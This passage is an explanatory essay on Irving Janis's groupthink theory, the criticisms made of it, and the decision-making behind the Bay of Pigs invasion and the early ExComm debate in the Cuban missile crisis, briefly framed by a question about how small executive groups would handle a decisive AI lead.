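# Groupthink and the quality of small-group decisions in crises

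## What is groupthink, and how is it supposed to arise?

Groupthink is the American psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when members of a close group want to agree so much that they fail to consider the alternatives realistically. Janis developed the theory in the early 1970s from some of the worst decisions American presidents and commanders had made, including the failure to prepare for the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. The theory is widely taught in psychology and management textbooks, and journalists often use the word for a committee's blunders. Janis used it more narrowly, for a chain of causes that starts with a group's make-up and situation and ends in a decision that is likely to fail.

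The theory bears on a question about AI. Some people argue that the arrival of very powerful AI would be safer with one clear leader than with several close rivals, because a clear leader would have time to be careful. Such a leader would hold a decisive AI lead, meaning an advantage in AI large enough that its holder could settle how people use the technology before rivals catch up. The gravest choices would then fall to a small executive group, meaning the handful of people who make the most serious decisions in a company or government. Those who favour a clear leader assume that this group would use its time well, but whether it would depends partly on how small groups deliberate under strain.

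### From Whyte to Janis

The writer William H. Whyte (1952) coined the word "groupthink" before the theory existed, in an article of the same name for the business magazine *Fortune*. He complained that American schools, large firms and popular fiction had begun to treat harmony with the group as a moral good. His target was "rationalized conformity", an openly held philosophy that the group's values are right and good as well as convenient, rather than instinctive conformity, a failing he thought as old as mankind. One of his examples was Herman Wouk's bestselling novel *The Caine Mutiny*, in which an officer relieves a cowardly captain of command during a typhoon and saves the ship. The book's moral is that the officer should have obeyed, and Whyte was dismayed at how warmly critics and readers agreed.

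Nearly twenty years later, Janis used the word in *Groupthink*, a 1971 article for *Psychology Today*. He did not mention Whyte, and compared the word to the vocabulary of George Orwell's *1984*. *Whyte-Out*, by Pol, Bridgman and Cummings, traces how historians of management lost sight of Whyte's authorship. The two men used the word quite differently. Whyte's groupthinkers defend conformity as a doctrine, whereas the members of Janis's groups do not notice that they are conforming and would probably say that they had talked the matter through.

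Janis came to the idea while reading about the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. According to the *Summary of Irving Janis' Analysis of Foreign Policy Case Studies*, what he read reminded him of behaviour he had seen in his research on tightly knit groups such as air crews and infantry platoons. One of these groups was made up of smokers who met to help one another quit. The members began pressing each other to accept that smoking was too addictive for almost anyone to quit. Janis concluded that success would have made the group unnecessary, and that its members had come to care more about keeping it going than about quitting.

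Janis followed with a book in 1972 and a revised edition in 1982. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of the research, lists the cases he built on. The four failures were Pearl Harbor, the decision to cross into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs, and Vietnam between 1964 and 1967. Janis contrasted them with two decisions he considered good, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The revised edition added the Watergate cover-up under President Nixon.

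### The definition

Janis defined groupthink as the way people think when concurrence-seeking becomes so strong in a cohesive group that it usually overrides "realistic appraisal" of other courses of action. Cohesion is how strongly members are attached to the group, whether through liking one another, shared pride or commitment to the task. Concurrence-seeking is the members' tendency to look for agreement instead of testing the proposal before them.

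Janis's 1972 book changed the wording slightly. In the version quoted in *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993), the striving for unanimity overrides members' *motivation* to appraise the alternatives. This places the fault in what people want, which fits Janis's starting point. Kennedy's advisers on the Bay of Pigs were among the most gifted people ever to serve an American government, so Janis ruled out stupidity as the explanation. He also thought it was not enough to examine each person's fears or prejudices separately, and concluded that something about the group must have caused the failure.

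Janis hedged the claim more than his popularisers have. He wrote that most close groups occasionally show a symptom or two of groupthink without much harm to their decisions. He also wrote that a group with well-defined roles and a tradition of critical inquiry probably decides better than any of its members would alone.

### The conditions

Janis's model begins with the conditions that make groupthink likely. The first is a moderate to high level of cohesion, which, as Aldag and Fuller stress, Janis treated as necessary but not sufficient. On his account, a group without it may still decide badly, but for some other reason. Groupthink also requires further conditions, which Janis looked for in the organisation around the group and in the situation facing it.

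The organisation can have four structural faults:

- insulation, meaning that the group works in isolation from outside experts and critics;
- a directive leader, who states or promotes a preferred option before the group has discussed the alternatives;
- no settled habit of working through a decision methodically;
- members of much the same social background and ideology.

In each of the first three conditions, the group lacks a safeguard. An outside expert, a leader who holds back or a fixed procedure would each force an objection into the discussion even if no member wanted to raise one. Similarity among members works a little differently, since people with the same background may have fewer objections to raise.

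The situation adds two kinds of pressure. One is high stress from an outside threat, combined with little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's. The other is a temporary loss of self-esteem, which may come from a recent failure, a task that seems too hard, or a dilemma in which every option looks morally wrong.

Janis developed this list of conditions over time. According to Esser, his 1972 book had four: cohesion, insulation, a leader who was not impartial, and a lack of methodical procedures. Janis inferred two more, similar backgrounds and high stress, from Watergate. He added low self-esteem last, although he did not see it in that case. Watergate was also the first case he studied to find out how generally the theory held, but it is a weak test of the conditions he inferred from it.

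Once the conditions are in place, groupthink is supposed to develop roughly as follows. Colleagues who are proud of their group meet under threat. The leader proposes a plan, and nobody can see a better one. Doubting the plan is uncomfortable because it means facing the danger again and disagreeing with people whose respect one values. Each member therefore favours reasons to think the plan is sound and examines its weaknesses less critically. The others hear no objections and grow more confident. Janis thought one could recognise a group in this state by eight symptoms.

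### The eight symptoms

The 1982 edition sorts the symptoms into three types, which *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) describes in full. The first is overestimation of the group, in which members share an *illusion of invulnerability* and take the *inherent morality* of their actions for granted.

At Pearl Harbor, Janis found the illusion of invulnerability in the circle around Admiral Kimmel, the naval commander in Hawaii. When Kimmel's intelligence chief reported that the navy had lost radio contact with the Japanese aircraft carriers, Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, the headland near Honolulu, without anyone knowing it. The carriers were on their way. Janis took the shared laughter as a typical sign of groupthink, though one joke is weak evidence of what a whole staff believed. For Vietnam, he relied on Bill Moyers, an aide to President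 Lyndon Johnson, who recalled after resigning an unspoken confidence that the other side would back down in the end.

Janis's example of assumed morality also comes from Vietnam. At their Tuesday lunches in 1966, Johnson and his closest advisers chose bombing targets by weighing the military advantage, the risk to American aircraft and pilots, the danger of drawing in other countries, and the likely civilian casualties. Janis wrote that they averaged these factors much as teachers mark examination papers. He suspected that having civilian deaths on the checklist let the group feel it had dealt with the moral question, but admitted that there was little evidence for this.

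The second type, closed-mindedness, consists of *collective rationalisation*, in which members explain away warnings, and *stereotypes* of the opponent as too evil to negotiate with or too weak and stupid to be dangerous. In the autumn of 1964, some of Johnson's policymakers predicted that six weeks of air strikes would bring North Vietnam to ask for talks. When someone asked what would happen if they did not, the answer was that another four weeks would certainly do it. After each later setback, the group agreed that slightly more effort would prove the policy right. Because its members saw Communism as a single worldwide apparatus, they overlooked North Vietnam's nationalism and its efforts to avoid Chinese domination.

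Kimmel's staff reasoned that Japan would never attempt a full-scale surprise attack on Hawaii, because that would start a war which the United States would surely win. According to Janis, they did not try to see the matter as Japan's leaders did. An analyst working alone could have made the same mistake. Jeanne Longley and Dean Pruitt raised a similar objection in 1980, according to a McGraw Hill textbook page. They argued that half of the symptoms are unrelated to concurrence-seeking, and that Janis had collected things which happened to occur together in six cases. The objection is strongest against the first two types of symptom, since overconfidence and contempt for an enemy can each arise without any wish to agree.

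The third type, pressure towards uniformity, lies closest to the heart of the theory. It has four symptoms:

- *self-censorship*: members keep their doubts from the group and play them down even to themselves;
- *an illusion of unanimity*: the others take silence for consent, so that the group looks more united than it is;
- *direct pressure*: members lean on anyone who questions the shared view;
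- *mindguards*: some members take it on themselves to keep unwelcome information or dissent from reaching the leader or the group.

Janis illustrated direct pressure with the treatment of doubters around Johnson, as described by James Thomson, a historian who had served in the State Department and the White House. The group "domesticated" its dissenters, who remained welcome as long as they kept their doubts from outsiders and did not challenge its fundamental assumptions. Johnson would greet one of them, Moyers, at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". In his 1971 article, Janis took his examples of self-censorship, false unanimity and mindguards only from the Bay of Pigs, so a good deal of the theory rests on that one case.

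Janis also expected groupthink to affect how a group treats outsiders. He argued that groups whose members are gentle with each other's ideas are often harsh towards their enemies. They readily resort to force, and members are reluctant to suggest that such decent people might be about to act inhumanely.

### The defects in the decision

The symptoms matter because of what they do to the work of deciding. The article of 1971 listed six faults in that work, and the book added one about objectives. Domsalla, in *Groupthink Precis*, notes on the edition of 1982, gives all seven. The group

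- discusses only a few courses of action, often just two;
- does not ask what it wants to achieve and which values are at stake;
- fails to look again at its preferred option for risks that were not obvious at the start;
- never returns to the options it rejected early on, to see whether it could make them cheaper or had missed some advantage;
- makes little or no effort to get estimates from experts;
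- welcomes facts and opinions that favour its choice and ignores the rest;
- spends little time on how bureaucratic delay, political opponents or plain accident might upset the plan, and so has nothing to fall back on.

Janis called the opposite of groupthink "vigilant decision making", in which a group searches widely for options, weighs risks openly and plans for setbacks. The seven marks of it that he listed in describing the Cuban missile crisis are mostly the reverse of the defects he associated with groupthink.

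Finally, Janis argued that a group whose decision-making has these defects has a low chance of success.

### Why members seek agreement

Janis explained groupthink as a response to stress. People who share responsibility for a vital decision face the possibility of a terrible mistake, and news of setbacks makes them doubt whether their past actions were wise or moral. Janis proposed that the symptoms are a joint effort to protect one another's self-esteem and calm. An illusion of invulnerability reduces anxiety about the risk, belief in the group's morality prevents shame and guilt, and a low view of the enemy adds some pride in the mission. He granted that this support can be useful, since frightened people who lose heart may be unable to act at all.

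In 1977 Janis and Leon Mann connected groupthink with a theory of how individuals handle painful choices. In Aldag and Fuller's summary, people facing momentous, emotionally charged problems think in a "hot" way that they do not use for routine ones. The stress pushes them into defensive avoidance, in which they stop searching, misread or forget warnings, and find excuses. In this theory, groupthink is defensive avoidance by a group.

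This account of the motive limits the theory's scope. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, a sceptical reappraisal in the magazine *The Psychologist*, argues that Janis meant the theory mainly for decisions under severe threat, often with little time, and not for every dull or timid committee. Janis had studied only governments, but he also expected the symptoms in business and industry, wherever small cohesive groups make the decisions.

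### Internalisation and compliance

People often go along with a group for reasons that have nothing to do with Janis's theory. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, many people gave way to a group even when the facts were obvious. In 1932, Richard Schanck had described what he called pluralistic ignorance, in which each person who disagrees keeps quiet because he believes he is the only one. Aldag cites both to show that if groupthink means no more than relying too heavily on agreement, Janis added nothing new.

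Janis added the claim that groupthink works mainly by internalisation, in which members adopt the group's norms and privately believe in the plan. This differs from compliance, in which a member agrees publicly but still thinks the plan is bad. Janis described groupthink as an unintended suppression of critical thought.

Janis reached this view by considering studies which found that people who feel accepted by a group conform less outwardly, presumably because they have less to fear from speaking up. This suggests that cohesion should produce more argument. Janis accepted the finding but held that cohesion also has an opposing effect. The closer the group, the more reluctant members are inwardly to disturb its unity, and the readier they are to believe that the leader's or the majority's proposal is sound. On this account, cohesion makes members less afraid to voice doubts but also less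 likely to have them. The theory does not specify which effect should be stronger in a given group, so its central prediction is hard to state precisely.

If silent members are merely complying, they still have doubts, and a safer way to voice them should bring them out. If they have internalised the group's view, they have few doubts to voice, and any challenge will have to come from people outside the group.

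Janis's own symptoms are hard to reconcile with his answer, because self-censorship and pressure on dissenters both imply that some members still have doubts. Playing down one's own doubts may be a halfway stage between compliance and internalisation, but the domesticated doubters around Johnson look more like people who complied. Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989 and, as Esser reports, found compliance in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions and internalisation in the others he counted as groupthink. Paul 't Hart, writing in 1990 about the secret arms sales of the Iran–Contra affair, described another process, which he called anticipatory compliance. President Reagan's subordinates did what they thought he wanted, more out of attachment to him than to each other. Such a group could show every outward symptom of groupthink with little of the fellow feeling that Janis put first.

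### Process quality and outcome

Groupthink is a theory about how groups make decisions. The quality of a decision cannot be inferred from its result, because a careless group may be lucky and a careful one may lose because of bad intelligence or an opponent's unforeseeable move. Process quality means how well a group searched for information and options, weighed them and planned, regardless of the outcome.

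The two are hard to keep apart in practice because people usually look for groupthink only after a disaster. Anyone who knows that a plan failed will find warnings the planners should have heeded, and will see their confidence as an illusion. If the plan had worked, the same confidence might have been seen as resolve. Much of Janis's evidence on Vietnam came from participants looking back on a policy that had already suffered repeated setbacks. His comparison with two successes helps somewhat, but he knew the results of those too.

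Cases in which the quality of the process does not match the quality of the result are therefore especially useful. Rose lists one possible example, Yetiv's 2003 study of American decisions in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. Yetiv reported signs of groupthink in decisions that turned out well, though Rose found the study's arguments weak. Such a case does not contradict the theory, which predicts only that groups showing groupthink will fail more often.

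Agreement is not proof of a bad process, because any group that reaches a decision by discussion has to converge. Aldag and Fuller make this objection to a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The study treated the rising number of groupthink signs in the last day before the launch as evidence of poor decision making, but the officials may simply have been settling on an answer. Aldag and Fuller add that decision quality is the model's only standard for judging groups. The model leaves out whether members will carry out the decision, which a group may have good reason to care about.

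### What would count against the theory

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, distinguish three readings of how the model's conditions produce groupthink. Under the strict reading, groupthink should occur only when all the conditions are present. Under the additive reading, it should grow stronger as more of them are present. Under the liberal reading, the effects depend on which particular conditions a group faces.

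The trial of the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking shows why the choice of reading matters. Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead studied the jury in 1992 and, according to Esser, found five of the seven conditions for groupthink but none of its symptoms or defects. No leader pushed for a verdict, and the jury worked methodically, which the researchers gave most of the credit for avoiding groupthink. This result is hard to square with the additive reading, under which five conditions should have produced at least some groupthink. It is consistent with the strict reading. It also fits the liberal reading, but that reading is hard to test because it can accommodate almost any result.

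In a 1989 passage that Aldag quotes, Janis wrote that finding a few of the eight symptoms is not enough to identify groupthink. An investigator must find practically all of them, along with the conditions and the defects. Many later users of the word have required far less. Aldag observes that in its loosest use, groupthink means whatever a group did before a bad result, and every failure would then confirm it. The model's size adds to this problem, because Rose counts 24 variables in it and an inquiry into almost any failed decision would find several.

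As Janis stated it, the theory makes predictions that could prove false. It predicts that close groups show the symptoms more often than loosely attached ones under the same conditions, and that the symptoms tend to occur together. It also predicts that groups with most of the symptoms search for information and plan less thoroughly than others, and that careless groups succeed less often than careful ones on problems of equal difficulty.

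The claim about internalisation needs another kind of evidence, because it concerns what people believed but did not say. If most of the silent members held firm private objections, Janis would have been wrong about the mechanism, though still right that the group had stifled dissent. Private memoranda, diaries and recordings from the time can sometimes settle this, but minutes of a harmonious meeting cannot. Historians now have many more of these private documents and recordings for Kennedy's two Cuban crises than Janis had in 1972.

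## What went wrong in the decision to invade at the Bay of Pigs?

In April 1961 some 1,500 Cuban exiles, recruited, armed and trained by the CIA, landed on the south coast of Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Papers and memoirs that have appeared since 1972 confirm that several of President John F. Kennedy's advisers kept their doubts to themselves. They give less support to Janis's explanation for their silence, and they show that some of the worst errors arose inside the CIA.

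### The plan Kennedy inherited

In March 1960 President Eisenhower approved a CIA programme to unite Cuban exiles behind a political front, broadcast propaganda, build a spy network in Cuba and train a small force to lead resistance groups there. Kirkpatrick (1961), the CIA's Inspector General, traced in *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* how the programme's cost grew from a budgeted $4.4 million to more than $46 million.

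The resistance never took hold. Most supply drops failed, Castro's police arrested the agents, and arms arrived from the Soviet bloc. So in November 1960 the CIA began training the exiles as a conventional landing force. The officials who supervised covert operations agreed that the original plan was obsolete, and some strongly doubted that anything short of American troops would remove Castro. Eisenhower let the preparations continue but, as Laykó (2017) notes, left the final decision to his successor.

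Kennedy received his first formal briefing as president on 28 January 1961 and had the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, examine the plan, which they judged favourably. According to a chronology that the Amark Foundation quotes, he asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, twice in early February whether the departments had settled their differences, and wanted to hear of any that remained. Bundy answered, in a reply also in the Amark Foundation's archive, that the CIA and the Defense Department were enthusiastic, while the State Department feared grave political consequences at the United Nations and in Latin America.

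On 11 March the CIA proposed a landing near Trinidad, a town close to the Escambray Mountains. Kennedy wanted something less conspicuous. Within four days the planners had moved the landing to the Zapata Peninsula, around the Bay of Pigs, because it had an airfield from which the exiles could appear to be flying their own missions. A swamp cut the beaches off from the interior. When Kennedy objected to landing at dawn, the planners had switched to a night landing by the next day.

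The Joint Chiefs told Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara in writing that none of the alternatives was as likely to succeed as the Trinidad plan. Yet McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk both said afterwards that they had thought the Chiefs preferred the Zapata plan. *Ships in the Night* (Gleijeses, 1995) cites both the letter and their testimony.

### The landing

On 15 April eight of the exiles' B-26 bombers attacked three airfields and, by the CIA's estimate, destroyed half of Castro's air force. A second raid was to destroy the rest at dawn on 17 April. The evening before, Kennedy told Rusk to cancel it unless there were overriding reasons not to. Rusk offered to let Charles Cabell, the CIA's deputy director, and Richard Bissell, who ran the project, telephone the President. Bissell's project chief and his military planner had warned him earlier that evening that cancelling the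 raid would be disastrous, but he and Cabell declined to call, and Rusk concluded that the raid was not vital.

The brigade had 1,511 men, and American intelligence estimated that Castro had 32,000 soldiers and 200,000 militia. At dawn Castro's remaining aircraft sank a supply ship and drove the other ships out to sea. The brigade fought until 19 April, when it ran out of ammunition. Kennedy refused to send American forces to save it because he feared that the Soviet Union would respond by moving on Berlin, according to the Kennedy School of Government's *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*. *New Light Shed On Cuba Fiasco*, from CBS News, reports 200 killed and 1,197 captured, though counts of the dead vary.

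### Janis's reading

Janis found six miscalculations behind the plan, which the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of reading notes on his book, lists. Kennedy's group believed that

- the cover story would hold;
- Castro's air force was useless;
- the exiles had high morale and would not need American troops;
- Castro's army was weak;
- the landing would set off uprisings;
- the brigade could escape to the mountains if it failed.

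Much of Janis's evidence that groupthink protected these beliefs concerns Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff. Schlesinger put strong objections in a memorandum to Kennedy and Rusk, but then asked only "a few timid questions" in the meetings. He later reproached himself bitterly for this and described an atmosphere of "assumed consensus". Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to one meeting, where Fulbright spoke against the invasion, but the President then went on to the next item without asking for reactions.

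Janis thought Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else but undermined them by the way he ran the meetings. Whenever somebody raised a tentative doubt, he let the CIA's representatives answer it immediately and did not ask whether others shared it. When he polled the members at the most important meeting, he left out Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about.

Janis described Robert Kennedy and Rusk as mindguards. Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General and the President's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him that the President had made up his mind and needed everyone's help. Rusk did not tell the group about the objections of three officials outside it, including his deputy, Chester Bowles.

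### What the doubters actually said

Schlesinger's dissent looks more complicated in his February 1961 *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*. He warned that the world would blame the United States however well it disguised its part, and that the new administration would lose its good name. But he conceded that the "drastic decision" might prove necessary, and suggested luring Castro into attacking Haiti first to cloud the moral issue. He did not discuss whether the brigade could win.

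Gleijeses cites further memoranda from Schlesinger to Kennedy in March and April. Kennedy therefore knew of Schlesinger's objections, and Schlesinger's silence in the meetings mainly kept them from the other advisers. His silence still mattered because an adviser who had doubts could not tell that Schlesinger shared them.

Kennedy already shared the worry about America's reputation, and he responded by making the operation less conspicuous. For that reason, the brigade landed in a swamp and flew obsolete bombers, and the CIA could not get the air strikes it wanted. More arguments like Schlesinger's might have led Kennedy to cancel the invasion, or they might have led him to scale it back again. The group needed somebody to point out that each concession to secrecy made a military failure more likely.

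Bowles's objection fits Janis's account more easily. In his memorandum to Rusk of 31 March, which Teaching American History in Maryland reprints in part, he called the operation a grave mistake and argued against going ahead "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop". Gleijeses confirms that the memorandum never reached Kennedy. Rusk had doubts too, but he admitted in his memoirs that he had never stated them explicitly in the planning sessions and that many of his colleagues believed he was in favour.

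The evidence for self-censorship and false unanimity is good, and Rusk's admission makes it better than what Janis had in 1972. Gleijeses himself allows for "a certain amount of groupthink".

### A team of strangers

Janis held that groupthink needs a cohesive group, and it is doubtful whether Kennedy had one. He had been president for less than three months. Rusk recalled that many of the advisers were strangers to one another and to Kennedy. General Maxwell Taylor, who led the official inquiry, said Kennedy had not personally known his Secretaries of State and Defense, and that the civilian leaders had not known the Joint Chiefs at all.

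*Beyond Groupthink* ('t Hart, Stern and Sundelius, 1997) includes a chapter on whether Kennedy's circle suffered from a "newgroup syndrome". People who have just joined a team may keep quiet because they do not yet know what the leader will tolerate or whose judgement to trust. This would explain Rusk's caution and the deference to Bissell, an experienced operator with a plan already in motion. It would also fit McCauley's finding that Kennedy's advisers complied without being privately convinced.

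Inexperience also explains a missed opportunity. Kennedy had asked General Andrew Goodpaster, who had handled the CIA's business with the White House under Eisenhower, to stay on for two months. According to Gleijeses, during that time nobody asked him about the Cuban operation or invited him to a meeting on it.

Schlesinger and Rusk had doubts and did not voice them. They did not describe losing those doubts out of loyalty to the group, which suggests that inexperience and deference mattered at least as much as cohesion. A defender of Janis could still argue that cohesion includes shared pride, and that a team that has just won an election may have plenty of it before its members know one another.

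*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (Raven, 1998) offers another variant on Janis's theory, comparing Kennedy's advisers with President Nixon's. It suggests that both groups had a "runaway norm", under which members tried to outdo one another in extreme action against an enemy. This is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's repeated efforts to tone down the Bay of Pigs plan. Raven's point that the Nixon group came close to succeeding in Watergate despite its bad decision-making habits is more telling.

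### Kennedy's political calculations

In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, Kramer (1998) re-examined both cases using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that were unavailable to Janis. Kramer concluded that much of this evidence does not support Janis's account, and that group members' efforts to stay cohesive mattered less than Janis had argued. In Kramer's view, Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson judged their options on Cuba and Vietnam, respectively, mainly by the political consequences, and wanted above all to avoid political losses and damage to their reputations. Both decisions may still have been seriously flawed, but Kramer attributes the flaws to how each president saw his choices.

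Kennedy had political reasons to go ahead with the invasion. In the 1960 campaign he had attacked Eisenhower's administration for its passivity towards Castro, and cancelling would have made him look passive too. The exiles would also have come home angry and talked. According to the Amark Foundation, Adolf Berle, who headed a task force on Latin America, passed on a CIA warning in February that dismantling the operation might cause "explosions in three or four countries". Politics also explains why Kennedy neither cancelled the invasion nor backed it fully. At a meeting on 17 February, according to the foundation's chronology, he preferred a milder course such as mass infiltration.

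Political calculation does not explain why Kennedy misjudged the odds. A president who cares about his reputation has good reason to find out whether an invasion will fail, since a public defeat would hurt him far more than calling it off. Kramer's account therefore explains what Kennedy wanted better than it explains why nobody made it clear to him that he could not get it.

### Different assumptions about failure

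Gleijeses, who interviewed many of the participants, concluded that the White House and the CIA each thought they agreed about the operation but expected different things if the landing failed. The White House believed that the brigade would escape into the countryside and fight on as guerrillas, and Taylor's inquiry found that this belief had greatly influenced the President. The CIA's leaders said they believed this too, but tacitly assumed that Kennedy would send in American troops before he let the brigade be defeated. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, later explained in handwritten notes that the planners had not objected to restrictions they thought unwise because they felt that in a real crisis "any action required for success would be authorized".

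If the CIA expected the Marines to rescue the operation, it could tolerate a worse beach or a smaller raid. That expectation would explain why the agency accepted one damaging restriction after another, which neither groupthink nor politics explains well. It would also help to explain why the planners had made no provision for rescuing the brigade.

The misunderstanding persisted despite some plain hints. On 12 April Kennedy announced publicly that American forces would not support an invasion. Two weeks earlier, Schlesinger had passed him a journalist's report that the exiles expected the United States to send in the Marines. Each side had reason to suspect that the other was counting on something different, but there is no sign that anyone discussed it openly.

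### The CIA's own inquiry

Kirkpatrick blamed his own agency, the CIA. After his team interviewed about 125 employees in six months, he concluded that CIA officials should have told the President that success had become doubtful and advised him to stop the operation. The agency had "no intelligence evidence" that significant numbers of Cubans would join the invaders. According to the National Security Archive (2026), the next CIA director burned most of the 20 copies of Kirkpatrick's report.

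*The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (Warner, 1998) compares the report with the reply by Tracy Barnes, Bissell's assistant. Barnes argued that the plan never had a fair test, because Castro's surviving jets destroyed the brigade's ammunition at sea. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Jack Pfeiffer, a CIA historian, later sided with Barnes and called the cancelled raid the most obvious cause of failure. In a covering note to Pfeiffer's unpublished draft, the CIA criticises the draft's polemical tone.

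Both sides had a personal stake. Barnes was defending his own work, and Kirkpatrick was rumoured to want Bissell's job. But Taylor's inquiry also judged that the brigade could not have held 40 miles of beach for much longer, even with control of the air. Bissell himself later said that the invasion had no chance without air cover, but that air cover would not have guaranteed success. Cancelling the raid probably hastened the defeat, but there is little reason to think that the invasion would otherwise have been likely to succeed.

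Warner finds a deeper error in how the CIA remembered its success in Guatemala in 1954. A small exile force had invaded and the president, Jacobo Arbenz, had fled, but the invaders had not beaten the Guatemalan army. American officials in the capital had pressed its officers in person to turn against Arbenz. Nobody was doing this in Cuba, and a CIA analysis had noted in February 1960 that Castro had filled the army with his followers. By March 1961 the planners were predicting that this army would largely disintegrate, an estimate Warner calls "wishful thinking disguised as analysis".

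Janis's description may fit these planners better than it fits the men in the Cabinet Room. They worked under severe pressure, and the project chief worked 80 hours a week. Their intelligence unit was inside the section planning the invasion, and the analysts who might have checked its work did not know the plans. The CIA's Chief of Operations received two warnings that the project was being perilously mismanaged, but declined to get involved.

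Even so, the planners did not all agree. In January 1961 the military planner, Colonel Jack Hawkins, wrote that the government should abandon the operation if it would not allow adequate air support. The project chief agreed and sent the paper to Bissell, who later said that it did not go much further than his office. Bissell also made the agency's main presentation to the President on 6 April, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that meeting. Kennedy thus heard about the plan from its chief advocate, and the doubts of the people who knew it best did not reach him.

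### What a better discussion could have found

The group could have caught several of the errors before the brigade sailed by asking careful questions. A map would have shown that men trapped at Zapata had no easy way to the mountains, and Hawkins could have told the group that most of the brigade had no guerrilla training. If asked directly, the Joint Chiefs would have said which site they preferred. Newspapers had been reporting on the exiles' camps for more than three months, so the advisers had good reason to doubt that anyone would believe the cover story.

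The hope of an uprising would also have looked weak under examination. On 11 March the CIA's planners counted about 1,200 guerrillas in Cuba and another 1,000 people engaged in conspiracy and sabotage. In a paper a month later, they reported nearly 7,000 "insurgents" in small, badly armed groups. Anyone who compared the two papers could have asked why the number had risen so much. But Kirkpatrick found that the planners did not leave formal copies with the President and his advisers, which made such comparisons harder.

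Other things would have remained unknown to the group. Nobody could know how the Cubans would react to a brigade that held out for weeks, or whether a second raid would destroy the remaining aircraft. The CIA had also hired gangsters to poison Castro and paid for the plot from the invasion budget, according to the National Security Archive. Warner thinks Bissell probably expected Castro to be dead before the landing, a hope Bissell was unlikely to share with a full meeting. Even the officers running the invasion did not know of the plot.

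The most useful question for Bissell was what would happen if the beachhead collapsed and Kennedy still refused to send troops. Bissell had no good answer. If someone had asked it, Kennedy might still have gone ahead, because cancelling had serious drawbacks, but he would have known that he might have to choose between sending in the Marines and losing the brigade.

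## Did Kennedy's advisers deliberate well in the missile crisis?

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm), which debated what to do until 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Janis regarded the group's work as a model of vigilant decision making. The case mattered to his theory because many of the same men had let the Bay of Pigs landing go ahead eighteen months earlier. Kennedy secretly recorded most of the meetings, and scholars have been able to listen to them since 1997. The recordings support Janis's view of the first week's debate better than his view of the rest of the crisis.

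### What had changed since the Bay of Pigs

Kennedy set up the ExComm with the earlier failure in mind. According to Steyer and Laroche (2013), in a book review for a management journal, the aim was to stop advisers from trusting experts uncritically, falling in with the President's opinion or letting domestic politics cloud their judgement. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare lists the changes in procedure that Janis thought important:

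- each member acted as a sceptical generalist and did not just speak for his own department;
- members were expected to talk frankly;
- the group called in outside experts;
- it split into subgroups;
- it held some sessions without its leader;
- Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, the President's special counsel, acted as critics.

The comparison is persuasive because the procedure changed while the people stayed nearly the same, but other things changed too. The CIA had a new director, John McCone, and Maxwell Taylor, who had led the inquiry into the Bay of Pigs, now chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By October 1962 the advisers had also worked together for a year and a half, and familiarity alone could have made them bolder. The task was different as well. In 1961 the CIA had presented a developed plan with an advocate behind it, while in 1962 the group had to work out its own response.

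### From an air strike to a blockade

Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy about the missiles on the morning of 16 October, and the group met twice that day. Kennedy at first believed the United States would have to bomb the sites. The historian Mark White has used transcripts and minutes to trace the debate from that point.

McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, raised the idea of a blockade on the first day. George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor and warned that bombing the missiles would be only the beginning of the trouble. Robert Kennedy wanted more force. He argued that an invasion made more sense because Khrushchev could replace bombed missiles within months, and he wondered aloud whether the United States could stage an incident to justify one.

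On 17 October, while the President was campaigning in New England, the former Secretary of State Dean Acheson pressed for military action. According to McCone's minutes, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, disagreed and argued for a blockade. The next day Thompson argued that a blockade would allow time for negotiation, during which the crisis could ease. By then Robert Kennedy had begun to change his mind and told his brother that Ball had "a hell of a good point" about what kind of country would make such an attack.

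Bundy, Acheson and McCone still favoured an air strike on 19 October. Robert Kennedy replied by comparing a strike to Pearl Harbor, and added that the Soviets needed some room to pull back. The President and most of the group were already moving towards the blockade, which he announced on television on 22 October.

These discussions were very different from those before the Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961, when Rusk kept his doubts to himself. The advisers kept several options open for days. Ball and Thompson, neither of them close to the President, helped change Robert Kennedy's mind, and the President gave up the course he had first preferred. Janis's description of this part of the crisis holds up well.

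### Robert Kennedy's memoir and the recordings

Janis had to rely on what participants said afterwards. The most influential account was *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969 after his death. Sheldon Stern, then a historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person outside the ExComm to hear the recordings of its meetings. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, written for the History News Network, he judges the memoir's account of those meetings largely fictional.

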